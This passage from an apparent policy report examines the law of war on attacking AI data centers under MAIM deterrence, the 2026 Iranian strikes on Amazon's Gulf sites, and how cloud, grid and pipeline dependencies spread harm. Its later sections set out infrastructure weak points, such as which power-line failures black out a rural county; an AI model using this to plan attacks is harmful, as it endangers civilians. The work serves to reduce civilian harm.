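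Separating military work from civilian services faces a serious feasibility problem. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers with technology companies in mind, says that many companies can't currently do it. When a government buys an ordinary commercial product, the paper adds, the only possible separation may be at the level of the user. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it computing power it couldn't get from government data centers alone. But a government that chooses to depend on a shared cloud has helped make separation infeasible, and it would be odd if that choice excused it entirely.

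The duty in Article 58 falls on governments at war, but a data center may belong to a private company in a country that isn't fighting. Klonowska and Schmitt cite reports that Israeli military intelligence stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. The people living near those servers were not under Israel's control, and the Netherlands was not a party to the conflict, so Article 58 fits their situation badly.

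### A training site with no military customer

The most important case for MAIM is a company training an advanced model for the public. No army uses the site, so an attacker would have to rely on the site's purpose to justify a strike.

Klonowska and Schmitt say a data center can be a target based on future military use only if that use is almost certain and its contribution to military action isn't hypothetical. It isn't enough that the data center once trained a model that an army now uses. Kalpouzos applied a similar rule to Amazon's campus in Indiana, which helped train Anthropic's Claude, a model that US forces reportedly used in the war with Iran. He told The Intercept that the campus could be a target if it were currently training the model for military operations, for example by improving how it classifies objects.

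Alcala and Nasu read "purpose" more broadly. They argue that a data center may be a military objective before any army uses it, and that a contract for military use can be sufficient evidence of an enemy's intent. They also suggest that servers might qualify because of their capabilities, for example if they are powerful enough to simulate battles in real time. Almost any large AI campus might then be a candidate. But Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that a data center is a target, and they still require a definite military advantage, which may be missing if the enemy has other computers that could do the same work.

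Even under the broader reading, a government that fears superintelligence would have only limited legal support for bombing a training run to protect its nuclear deterrent. The attack would prevent a capability that might never appear, and the ICRC's commentary rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages". Under the Pentagon's manual, the advantage need not be immediate, but it cannot be speculative. The attacker's case would be stronger if the rival government had announced it wanted the system for military dominance, or had already signed a contract to use it.

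If the training site is not a military objective, Article 58(b) doesn't require anyone to build it away from a city. A government can still adopt remote siting as a policy. It might be wise not to cite Article 58(b) as the reason, because that would suggest that the government regards the site as a military objective, and a rival could quote the statement back. Choosing a remote location would not by itself suggest this, unless the site were on a military base or somewhere else of military importance.

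### How distance changes the proportionality test

Suppose a government is considering a wartime strike on a shared data center. It expects the strike to kill 200 people if the building is beside an apartment block, or ten night-shift workers if it is in a desert. The military advantage is the same in both places. A commander who would have to reject the first strike as excessive might lawfully approve the second. Remote siting thus protects the neighbors but also removes a legal obstacle to the strike.

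The duty to choose the least dangerous target has a similar effect. If a country has two equally valuable military data centers, one in a suburb and one in the desert, an attacker that needs to destroy only one must choose the desert site. This lowers the risk to people in the suburb and to civilians overall, but raises it for workers at the desert site. But distance matters only after the attacker has shown that the building is a military objective. An isolated civilian data center remains a civilian object, even if an attack would kill nobody.

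The ten workers would normally count as civilians. They would lose their protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, this requires an act that is likely to cause military harm, causes it directly and is meant to help one side against the other. Someone who repairs a commercial cloud's cooling system would probably not meet that test. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy might argue that an engineer who refines a model for identifying military targets does.

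### Whether lost services count

Moving a data center away from a city doesn't reduce the harm from losing its services, and lawyers disagree about how much of that harm belongs in the proportionality test. Klonowska and Schmitt say an attacker must count foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage, including indirect ones. They would count suffering caused by the loss of critical medical services, but not mere inconvenience. For example, they would leave out the trouble people in Dubai had reaching their bank accounts, unless it led to something like severe hunger. The law is unsettled on the cases in between, in which important systems stop working but nobody is physically hurt.

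Governments have the same disagreement about cyber operations. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states whose published positions mention what counts as an "attack". Six required physical harm or something close to it, and six were undecided. The other 12 took a broader view, which can include disabling a system without damaging it. Israel requires physical damage, but it would count shutting down a military airfield's power as an attack if this was expected to make an aircraft crash. Only 11 states had addressed whether data is an object that the law protects. Seven said it is, two said it isn't and two were undecided.

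This matters a great deal for MAIM, under which sabotage is expected to stop short of missiles. If disabling a data center by cyberattack isn't legally an "attack", the proportionality test doesn't apply. The saboteur would still have to direct the operation at a military objective and take constant care to spare civilians, but those duties are less specific than the proportionality test. And because the law of war applies only during armed conflict, covert sabotage in peacetime could fall outside these rules.

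To illustrate the problem, Biggio and Kastelic describe malware aimed at a power grid that supplies two data centers. One runs military simulations and the other holds civilian social security records. The malware is expected to start fires in both. Everyone would call this an attack because of the fires. But only governments that regard data as an object would have to weigh the loss of the records as damage in itself.

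Under the narrower views, a strike on an isolated commercial cloud data center could pass the proportionality test even if it disrupted services for millions of people, because few people nearby would be injured. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warns that data centers face a heightened threat of cyber and physical attack in wartime. Even a government that wanted to count every lost service would struggle, because it usually can't find out which services a building supports.

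### The law on starting a war

These rules govern how states fight, and a separate body of law governs whether they may use force at all. The UN Charter prohibits force between states except in self-defense or when the Security Council authorizes it. An attack that breaks the Charter is illegal even if it hits only a military objective and kills nobody. In a 2026 statement to a UN forum, the ICRC said that nothing in humanitarian law legitimizes aggression or any other use of force that the Charter forbids.

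A strike under MAIM would have great difficulty meeting the Charter's conditions. Article 51 recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments, including the United States, also claim a right to act against an imminent attack. But a training run is not an armed attack, and a rival that feared what the finished model might do months or years later would find it hard to call the danger imminent.

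The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Israel said it had acted to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The raid killed few people, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

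## What happened to civilians when data centers were struck in 2026?

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf on March 1, 2026, and Iran attacked sites in Bahrain again over the following months. Almost all the known harm to civilians came from disrupted services. People in the Gulf had trouble using banks, payment firms and a taxi and delivery app, and some of Amazon's customers permanently lost data. Amazon has not publicly reported any deaths or injuries.

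### The first strikes

The war was a day old, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases after US and Israeli strikes killed its leader, Ali Khamenei. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organizations, had operated data centers in Bahrain since 2019 and in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since 2022.

Amazon first wrote that "objects" had hit a data center in the UAE, causing sparks and a fire. It confirmed that drones were responsible nearly 36 hours after its first report of trouble, according to The Stack, a technology news site. In that confirmation, reproduced in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, Amazon said that "two of our facilities were directly struck" in the UAE and blamed the damage in Bahrain on "a drone strike in close proximity to one of our facilities". The strikes damaged buildings and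 cut off power, and water used to fight the fires did more damage.

Other accounts of the Bahrain damage differ slightly. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense research institute, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) says that a drone landed nearby, and Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* mentions a nearby explosion and a local power problem. All of these could be true, since a drone exploding beside a building can throw debris at it and cut its power. Amazon's statement does not make clear what Iran was aiming at. But if an explosion could disable a data center without hitting it, a house equally close would also have been in danger.

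### Why the backups weren't enough

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Amazon places a region's zones far enough apart that a single fire or flood shouldn't reach two of them. It also keeps them within about 100 kilometers of each other so customers can copy data between them almost instantly. The UAE region has three zones.

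A bank might run its app in two zones and copy every payment from one to the other. If a fire destroys the first zone, the app keeps running in the second, and the bank's customers may not notice. This protection depends on the zones failing independently. If each zone has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, the chance that a particular pair fails on the same day is one in a million. A region with three zones has three such pairs, so it would lose two zones on the same day about once every 900 years. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same day.

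The drones disabled two of the three UAE zones. A bank that used only those two would have had nothing left running in the region. Customers with a copy in the third zone were better off, but many of them would have needed its computers at the same time. Some services also have to confirm each change with a majority of their copies, so they can stop even when one copy survives. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) likewise attributes the failure of standard cloud backups to damage at several sites at once.

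404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that Amazon told customers to recover from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". That helped only customers who already had a copy elsewhere or could still reach their data. RUSI points out that this weakens the case for requiring data to stay within a country's borders. Governments may want this rule for control, but in a small country it can leave a bank with nowhere safe to keep its backup.

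### What people lost

The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Other companies use these services, such as storage and databases, to run their own products. Tom's Hardware lists three large banks that reported problems: Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. The payment firms Hubpay and Alaan also reported problems, as did Careem, which people in the Gulf use to order taxis and deliveries, and Snowflake, which manages data for other companies.

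These reports show which companies had trouble, but not how many people were affected or for how long. Counting all of a bank's customers would overstate the harm, because some could presumably still use a card or visit a branch. Governments would struggle to produce a better figure because, according to RUSI, most states don't know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud sites.

The list includes no hospitals, emergency services or water suppliers, so most of the known harm was probably inconvenience and lost income. But losing access to a bank account is worse during a bombardment, because a family trying to leave the city may need to pay for a taxi, fuel and a hotel that day. Drivers who get work through an app also can't earn while it is down.

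### Iran's reasons

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts US military work there. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, the US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, but the military didn't disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that the Pentagon keeps more sensitive work in US-only facilities. He thought the strikes might have affected contractors' data or data that the military didn't use in operations.

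RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately, but highly unlikely that it knew whether American or Israeli forces were using them. (Lawyers who think the strikes were unlawful rely partly on this lack of evidence.) If RUSI is right, Iran couldn't have counted on doing much military damage. The commentary suggests Iran may have seen other benefits in the attack, which could scare off foreign investors, whom Gulf governments had courted with cheap land and energy, and make ordinary people feel the war by interrupting their banking and shopping.

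In that case, the harm from lost services may have been part of the purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to stop an AI project and would rather not hurt anyone else. An attacker who wants to disrupt daily life will choose sites that many people depend on, wherever those sites are.

After the March 1 strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the IRGC's list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. At the end of March the IRGC threatened major US technology companies again, accusing them of links to the assassination of Iranian officials. It advised their employees to leave their workplaces, according to International Business Times' *Iran targets US-linked firms*. Technology companies mostly put their offices in cities, where their employees live. If an enemy treats a whole company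 as a target, building its data centers in remote places does not protect the people in its offices.

### Later attacks in Bahrain

The attacks were most frequent in Bahrain. On March 23 Amazon reported that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region for the second time that month. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether a drone had hit a data center or exploded nearby. On April 1, a day after the IRGC's new threat, Iran struck the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telephone company, in Hamala. Batelco hosted some of Amazon's equipment there. The strike started a fire, which Bahrain's civil defense teams brought under control. A second availability zone failed in April, and Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline.

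The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. Two entries in METIS, a database of conflict events with a disclaimer that it cannot verify its sources, describe subsequent strikes on data centers in Bahrain. According to METIS's *Missile event in Bahrain on Tue 21st July 2026* (2026), the IRGC struck a Batelco data center in Askar on July 18. On July 21 it fired cruise missiles that hit the building and the electrical substation that supplied it. METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* (2026) records attacks on Amazon's site in Zallaq on July 22 and 24. After the last attack, the IRGC claimed to have destroyed "the remnants" of the data center.

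On July 21, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed the claim when BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* was published. Bloomberg later examined images from a European satellite and found damage at both Zallaq and Askar, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The images weren't sharp enough to show how bad the damage was. Iran's claim to have hit the sites is therefore well supported, but there is less support for its claim to have destroyed them.

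These cruise missile attacks apparently caused no new outages. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* explains that Amazon had moved its customers elsewhere long before. The first drones, with two hits and a near miss, disrupted people's lives far more than several missiles did in July. The harm to users depended mainly on whether they still relied on the building when it was attacked.

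### What Amazon could restore

On March 2, Amazon expected recovery to take at least a day. On April 30, it said that restoring its operations in both countries would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). It stopped billing customers there and urged them to move everything they could still reach. Some customers' programs in the UAE were still running normally at that point.

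On September 15 Amazon announced that some of the data was gone. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers in the UAE lost data they kept only in one of the three zones, while Amazon continues to work on the other two. Customers in Bahrain lost everything they kept only in that region. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand. It promised Bahrain customers another update in early 2027 and said it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE.

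Amazon said most customers had already resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The company didn't say how many had not. Keeping a second copy in another country costs money, so the losses probably fell most heavily on small organizations. A shop that lost its customer records might never recover them, even though the banks' apps were working again.

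### Deaths, injuries and nearby homes

In its statements about March 1, Amazon describes damage to buildings and equipment and mentions its operators' safety only as something to check before repairs. The absence of reported casualties is good evidence that few or no people died, but weaker evidence that nobody was hurt. Arif writes in *Iran Miss!le Targets Amazon Cloud Facility in Bahrain* that there were no reports of casualties from the April 1 attack on Batelco's headquarters. METIS lists casualties from the July 21 missiles as unknown.

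It is hard to say how much distance from homes contributed to this, because Amazon doesn't publish the addresses of its data centers and reports on the UAE strikes don't give the distance to the nearest houses. Reports on the Bahrain strikes do name the towns. Zallaq and Askar are small coastal towns well south of the capital, Manama, while Hamala is closer to the main built-up area. A telephone company's headquarters is also a workplace for people not involved in cloud computing.

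Bahrain could hardly follow the advice to build far from cities, because it is only about 50 kilometers long and has roughly 1.6 million people. A site at Zallaq or Askar would exceed the American population guideline for reactors, because most Bahrainis live within 20 miles (32 kilometers) of either town. A data center with no reactor might need much less distance, but a developer in Bahrain can choose only between more and less crowded places. The UAE has far more desert to build in.

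The attacks are therefore a poor test of how much remote siting reduces injuries. Measuring that would require comparing similar strikes on data centers at known distances from housing, and knowing how many weapons missed or fell short. The Gulf strikes show that an attack can badly damage a data center without causing mass casualties. Distance may explain this, but so may accurate weapons, sturdy buildings, small staffs or luck.

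### A wartime cloud and a peacetime training site

Iran was already under heavy bombardment when it hit these sites, so it had little reason to worry that damaging a few Amazon buildings would start a war with the United States. Its strikes are therefore weak evidence that another government would carry out a MAIM threat in peacetime, when doing so would risk starting such a war. The strikes do remove one reason to doubt that a government would act on the threat, which was that no state was known to have used physical force against a commercial public cloud before March 2026.

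The Gulf sites were also general cloud facilities with many outside users. The owner of a campus used only for training would have more trouble recovering from an attack. A bank with a backup can move its app to ordinary servers in Europe within days. An AI company can store a copy of its half-trained model elsewhere, but if it lost its training campus, it would need a comparable number of advanced chips to continue training. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

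Amazon's slow recovery fits the earlier estimate that losing a large AI site would set its owner back months or more. But Amazon was rebuilding in a war zone, and Iran attacked its Bahrain sites again before it had restored them. A company rebuilding in peacetime might be faster.

The threat closest to the MAIM case was the IRGC's threat against OpenAI's Stargate data center in the UAE, a $30 billion project built for AI. The July attacks instead hit an American company's already damaged sites in Bahrain. Iran said those attacks were retaliation for the US bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in Iran. If a rival sabotaged a state's AI training campus, that state might likewise attack whichever of the rival's data centers it could reach. Those could be ordinary cloud sites close to homes, in a country that had no part in the dispute.

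## Would distance protect the services that share the same computers and power?

Moving an AI campus away from a city would do little to protect the services it provides to city residents, because they would still rely on its chips over a network. The move could also make a power failure worse for the campus's new neighbors, since a gigawatt campus takes a much larger share of the supply on a rural grid than on an urban one. Services would be safer if operators used separate computers for training and public use, ran AI separately from other cloud work, and kept the campus's power supply separate from everyone else's. Operators have done some of this, but sharing is usually cheaper.

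### Training and public use on the same chips

Nobody publishes how many AI chips only train models, how many only answer users, and how many do both. The best public estimate of who uses AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which adds research, training and inference together for each of five leading developers. Epoch AI has also concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. That finding covers a whole company two years ago, so it doesn't show what the public would lose if a particular campus stopped.

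The uses of a campus can also change quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its model Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, with more than 220,000 chips, and said the extra capacity would go directly to Claude's paying subscribers. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (Ji) reports that Musk's company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips. A rival that bombed the site that summer to stop Grok's training would have disrupted service for Anthropic's customers.

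Other large sites handle training and inference at the same time. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as users of that campus. Cursor did part of its own model's training there, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. OpenAI announced in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) that it had begun running training and inference at Abilene, Texas, soon after the first chips arrived.

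Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are more specialized. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* contrasts them with ordinary data centers, which run millions of separate programs for many customers. Fairwater is for training and running AI models, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A strike there should do less damage to banking or email than a strike on an ordinary cloud building. But Microsoft designed the sites to switch between training and serving users, and it links them so that several can work on one training job. The chips on such a job have to keep exchanging results, and if some fall behind, the rest sit idle, so losing one site could interrupt work in another state.

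Public evidence doesn't show that any of these campuses is used only for training. Amazon's campus in Indiana is known mainly for helping to train Claude, but Anthropic says that it both trains and runs Claude on Amazon's chips, without saying which sites do which.

### Outages at AI services

On September 3, 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together. Grok and Claude began having problems at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time. Grok was down for about three and a half hours, and Claude had errors for nearly three. ChatGPT's problems began at 7:43 a.m. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed about half an hour later, but a second period of errors followed.

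SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese article by 杨 based on reporting by The Information, says construction work accidentally affected a power line and names Anthropic and Google as affected customers. Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure problem, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that the Grok, Claude and ChatGPT failures had a common cause. Some users suggested instead that people who lost Grok and Claude may have rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, according to ITPro.

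If the Memphis failure did cause Claude's errors, damage to one power line interrupted two competing services. Even if it didn't, the outages that morning showed that a second supplier can be a weak backup. Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three services had problems for the same 93 minutes, counting OpenAI's two periods of errors as one. If another service is working, a business still can't switch to it automatically unless engineers have already set up the connection.

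OpenAI reported a longer outage on July 23 of that year, when some users had trouble with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and other products for almost seven hours. Network maintenance had gone wrong at an infrastructure supplier, disrupting traffic in and out of one region. The supplier's automatic defenses against malicious traffic then caused a second round of failures. Even undamaged computers there could have been useless to people outside the region, so a remote campus also needs network routes that an attacker can't easily cut.

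None of the companies said how many people these failures affected, and there are no reports of deaths or injuries. Most of the harm was probably lost work. Future failures could do more serious harm as hospitals and governments come to rely on these models, and a destroyed campus would be out of service for much longer than a morning.

### AI beside banks and tax offices

Cloud companies sell AI from many of the same regions in which they run ordinary software for banks, hospitals and governments. No public count shows how many buildings or regions contain both, but the overlap seems to be growing. Two Naval War College professors, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, note that operators are refitting many existing data centers to hold AI chips alongside conventional ones. Anthropic says that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly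 need computing in their own region to meet legal requirements, and it is adding capacity for inference in Asia and Europe through Amazon.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Others used the rest, so a building full of AI chips could be doing work unrelated to a race to superintelligence.

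Amazon's outage in October 2025 shows how far a failure in one region can spread. It began in Northern Virginia late on October 19, Pacific time, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automatic system that updates the network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. After an unusual delay, one program replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another program then deleted the old list because it was out of date. The database then had no address in the region, so other computers couldn't find it.

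Amazon restored the address in less than three hours. By then, the system that tracks Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and the backlog overwhelmed it when it tried to catch up. Programs already running on Amazon's rented servers mostly stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon. People who phoned businesses that used Amazon's call-center service heard busy tones or silence.

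During a large AWS outage, the messaging app Signal stopped working, and Slack, Zoom and thousands of websites and apps had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. Mintlify's *AWS US-EAST-1 Regional Control Plane Outage* (2025), a summary on a software company's site, also lists Lloyds Bank and HMRC, the British tax authority. If that list is right, a fault in Virginia interrupted banking and tax services for people about 6,000 kilometers away, and building the data centers another hundred kilometers from Washington would not have helped them.

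Some customers had trouble even though their computers were in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers everywhere who used a common type of login couldn't reach Amazon's data analysis service, because its software checked their details with a system in Virginia. But customers who kept a live copy of their database in another region could still use it, although it lagged behind the Virginia version.

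This was a software fault that damaged no machines, so it is a better guide to the effects of a cyberattack than to those of a missile. A missile that destroyed one building might disrupt fewer services, because Amazon spreads a region over several zones. But the building would take months to replace, and the drone strikes in the Gulf showed that an attacker can hit more than one zone. If an AI cluster in a shared region were attacked, the danger to other customers would depend on what they share with it. A bank's software in the next building could survive a strike on the cluster but fail if the attack also cut a network or power connection serving both.

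### When a gigawatt disappears from the grid

The power plants on a grid have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. If a large plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles per second (50 in Europe and most of Asia). If reserve plants can't make up the difference fast enough, automatic switches cut off whole neighborhoods to keep the rest of the grid running.

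Losing a large customer has the opposite effect. The generators are suddenly supplying more power than is being used, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators respond by reducing generation, although Power Magazine notes that some generators may already be at their minimum output. If frequency or voltage goes too high, generators can shut down to protect themselves, which can turn the surplus into a shortage.

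This has been tested by accident several times at data centers in Virginia. On July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic switches reconnected the line several times, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Each short circuit lowered the voltage nearby to 25–40 percent of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

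The data centers' own equipment then disconnected them from the grid. To protect their computers, many data centers switch to backup power after three voltage dips in a minute. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, most of it at the third dip, and much of it did not return for hours because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand. Its frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 cycles per second, and settled after about four minutes. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal before operators brought it down. NERC found that data centers accounted for all the lost demand, so the homes nearby apparently kept their power.

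A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another Virginia line out of service, according to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to their backup generators. The drop in demand raised the voltage so much that a second group, using about 1,100 megawatts, also left the grid. PJM's total demand fell by almost 4 percent, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and it reported no significant effect on reliability.

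A strike on a single campus that removed one gigawatt of demand from PJM's grid would be a much smaller shock than the one the grid absorbed in July 2026, which is fairly reassuring. An attack on a substation or power plant could be worse, because other customers might lose power and the voltage disturbance could cause more data centers to disconnect. NERC says operators have long planned for the sudden loss of generators, but not for losing so much demand at once. They must also control how quickly large customers reconnect, since several gigawatts of demand returning at once could cause a new imbalance.

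If an attack hits both a campus and its power supply, the effects on the grid sometimes partly cancel out. If a 1,000-megawatt plant on the public grid and a 1,000-megawatt campus go down at the same moment, supply and demand fall by the same amount, so the frequency barely changes. If the attacker disables only the plant, as Hendrycks suggested in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, the campus and the nearby city have to compete for the remaining power. The less violent attack could therefore cause a longer blackout in the city.

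### Public power and private power

Grid-connected campuses differ in how much backup they have. The Virginia data centers could disconnect from the grid and keep working because they had batteries and generators. At its Atlanta site, Microsoft left out on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips. It says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that the local grid is reliable enough without them, and that omitting them lowers the cost and lets the site open sooner. Microsoft expects power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. That figure can't account for a deliberate attack. If someone disabled the grid around the site, the chips would stop almost immediately, and their users would have to rely on other sites.

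SpaceXAI's campuses began with their own generators. E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center* reports that Colossus 1 initially ran on more than 30 gas turbines, each the size of a truck trailer. It now has three electrical substations, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* tracks in satellite images. For Colossus 2, the company put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. On November 29, 2026, Musk said that the campus was also getting a connection of almost another gigawatt to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the authority had not confirmed the amount or given a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts.

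A campus with no grid connection can't disturb the grid when it shuts down, and an attack on its power plant wouldn't cut off its neighbors' electricity. But having its own plant doesn't protect the people who use the campus's computers. It may expose them more, because a campus that relies on one plant shuts down when that plant does, whereas a grid can draw on hundreds of plants.

The separation from the grid may not last, either. Developers often install their own turbines because they can't get a large enough grid connection in time, and they connect later if they can. A campus with both could switch to the grid if an attacker disabled its turbines. Unless its connection has a strict limit, the campus could then add hundreds of megawatts of demand within seconds.

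Most new private plants burn gas, and a campus that takes it from a pipeline serving homes and public power plants still shares a possible target with them. If the campus suddenly stops, the effect on the pipeline is mild, because gas can build up in the pipe for a while. A break in the pipe is more serious, since everyone downstream may lose heating or electricity. A developer in rural Utah has proposed a campus with a nine-gigawatt power station and its own gas pipeline, according to the Modern War Institute article. This would separate the campus's supply more fully, although the pipeline would still need a source of gas. There seems to be no public count of how many AI campuses share a gas line, a substation or a power plant with their neighbors.

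### Why a rural grid has less to spare

The Virginia line failures did not black out the surrounding towns, partly because power could reach them by other routes. Cities usually have many transmission lines and substations, so operators can send power around a damaged one. A thinly populated area may have only one or two lines because its few customers have not needed more.

A gigawatt campus would use most of the electricity in such a district. At San Diego's average rate of use, a county of 50,000 people needs about 30 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what the campus would use. Suppose two lines serve the county and the campus, and each can carry 600 megawatts. If an attacker destroys one, the other can't supply the 1,030 megawatts they need together. Automatic equipment may then disconnect the second line to keep it from overheating, which would black out the whole county. If the campus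 immediately cuts its use by at least 430 megawatts, the homes keep their power. Their supply therefore depends largely on whether the campus has agreed to be cut off first and has equipment that can do it quickly enough.

If the attacker destroys the campus but leaves the lines alone, the county has far more capacity than it needs. The danger is a sudden rise in voltage, which a small network has less equipment to control. The frequency would probably change little, because a rural network usually shares its frequency with a much larger grid.

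A campus can also improve a rural grid, since its owner may pay for new lines and substations that neighbors can use. But neighbors who come to depend on that equipment may lose power if the campus is attacked. A remote site might spare thousands of people from blast and debris while making a few thousand others more likely to lose electricity. That would probably save lives overall, provided someone has planned backup power for the local hospital and water pumps. But the same rural residents would face both the remaining physical danger and the blackout.

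### Ways to limit the harm, and what they cost

Companies could reserve some campuses for training. An attack on one would then interrupt few outside users, and a rival could more easily distinguish the campus from one that runs consumer services. The main cost is the lost income from other uses of the chips. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin, so keeping the site for its own training would have given up about $15 billion a year, more than the $12.9 billion Epoch AI estimates the site cost to build. No owner of the campuses described here has promised to keep one for training only. Microsoft's Fairwater design partly does this by separating AI from ordinary cloud work.

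Another drawback of training-only sites is that a strict rule against serving the public would prevent their use as a reserve in an emergency. Without such a rule, a company that loses a site serving the public can pause experiments elsewhere and use those chips to answer users. This reserve could be large, because experiments took up most of OpenAI's computing in 2024. A better rule might keep the public from depending on a training site in normal times but let the site take over when another fails.

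Backup capacity elsewhere protects users most directly, because it works no matter what stopped the original site. Its cost depends on how many sites share the work. Suppose a service needs one gigawatt of chips. With two sites, each must be able to run the whole service, so the company needs a second gigawatt, which would cost another $44 billion at Epoch AI's typical price. With five sites of 250 megawatts each, any four can run the service, and the spare capacity costs about $11 billion, but the service fails if an attacker disables two sites.

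Some companies already spread their work across regions or suppliers. Amazon offers databases that keep copies in several regions, and these helped in October 2025. Anthropic has agreements to get computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, but Claude still had errors for nearly three hours on September 3. Having several suppliers helps when one fails only if the others have enough idle chips and the software can move users to them quickly.

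Sites with more backup equipment would fail less often, but no amount of it would protect a site from a direct hit. People interviewed by The Information said the first two Colossus sites opened with only a fraction of the spare equipment that other large cloud companies install. Early power failures stopped researchers' work for hours and destroyed some training progress. After the September outage, SpaceX's new managers were adding backup power and cooling and testing sites more fully before opening them. They expected this to slow construction considerably, a serious drawback for a company that had advertised its speed to investors.

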